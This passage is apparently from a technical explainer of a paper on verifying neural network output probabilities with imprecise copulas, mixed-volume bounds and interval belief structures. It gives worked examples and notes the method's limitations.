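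Because the weights sum to 1, the limits on some weights can sometimes be used to tighten the limits on others. Suppose three intervals have weights in [0.2, 0.4], [0.2, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.9]. The first two weights total between 0.4 and 0.8, so the third must be between 0.2 and 0.6. The algorithm tightens the limits this way after each affine layer, because it needs accurate limits on the percentiles that each interval covers.

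An imprecise copula is the set of all copulas between a lower bound Q⁻ and an upper bound Q⁺. The bounds are quasi-copulas, which share most properties of copulas but may give some rectangles a negative volume, as Fréchet's lower bound does for three variables. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues also require that at least one true copula lies between the bounds and that no tighter bounds enclose the same set. An older definition allowed pairs of bounds with no copula between them. With such a pair, a verifier could have proved anything, as with the contradictory constraints discussed earlier.

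To bound the weight of a rectangle, the algorithm uses what Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues call mixed volumes. In the formula for V, two corners have a plus sign and two have a minus sign. The lower volume uses the lower bound at the plus corners and the upper bound at the minus corners:

V⁻ = Q⁻(u₂, v₂) + Q⁻(u₁, v₁) − Q⁺(u₂, v₁) − Q⁺(u₁, v₂)

The upper volume does the reverse:

V⁺ = Q⁺(u₂, v₂) + Q⁺(u₁, v₁) − Q⁻(u₂, v₁) − Q⁻(u₁, v₂).

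Suppose nothing is known about the dependence, so Q⁻ and Q⁺ are Fréchet's bounds, and the rectangle is [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1]. At three of its corners the bounds are equal, with the values 1, 0.5 and 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5) they are 0 and 0.5. Therefore

V⁻ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

V⁺ = 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Both limits are attainable, the lower one by variables at opposite percentiles and the upper one by variables at the same percentile.

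Partial knowledge of the dependence narrows the range of possible probabilities. In the small network, the rectangle for the bad outputs, [0.75, 1] × [0.75, 1], has a weight between 0 and 0.25 if the dependence is unknown. If the engineer knows that the two inputs are at least as likely to be low together as independent inputs would be, Q⁻ becomes uv and the lower limit rises to 0.0625. The network then produces a bad output between 6.25% and 25% of the time, so it would fail a 5% limit whatever the exact dependence.

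When the marginals are also described by interval belief structures, the edges of each rectangle are uncertain. The algorithm computes the lower weight on the smallest rectangle the limits allow and the upper weight on the largest.

Mixed volumes give sound bounds, but these can be much too wide. For the central square, [0.25, 0.75] × [0.25, 0.75], Fréchet's bounds give a weight between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, because the first variable is between its 25th and 75th percentiles only half the time. The formula treats the square's four corners separately, so it can combine values that no single copula has. The lower volume can also be negative, in which case 0 is a better lower limit.

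Storing a separate range for each combination loses more information. In the small network with two intervals per input and unknown dependence, each of the four combinations has a weight between 0 and 0.5. The weights of the two combinations with x₁ ≤ 0 must add up to 0.5, but the separate ranges allow any total from 0 to 1. As a result, the new method's upper bound on the probability that x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1.5 is 1, while the older addition rule for unknown dependence gives 0.5. Keeping the totals as constraints and solving a linear program could avoid this, but it would take more computation.

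The index map works as before, except that each combination now has a lower and an upper weight. The algorithm uses these weights to bound the probability that several neurons are all below given percentiles. The lower bound is either the sum of the lower weights of the combinations that qualify or 1 minus the sum of the upper weights of all the others, whichever is larger. The upper bound swaps the lower and upper weights and takes the smaller result. According to Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues, these bounds define a valid imprecise copula on the grid, which the next layer can use.

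The paper contains a complete algorithm, but no full proofs of its propagation rules, no implementation and no experiments. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, because the grid has one dimension per neuron. With only two intervals per neuron, the grid for one 50-neuron layer of an ACAS Xu network would have about 10¹⁵ cells. The lists also grow after every affine layer, since each combination produces a new interval. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues expect that a practical version will need better ways to merge intervals between layers, and each merger will loosen the bounds.
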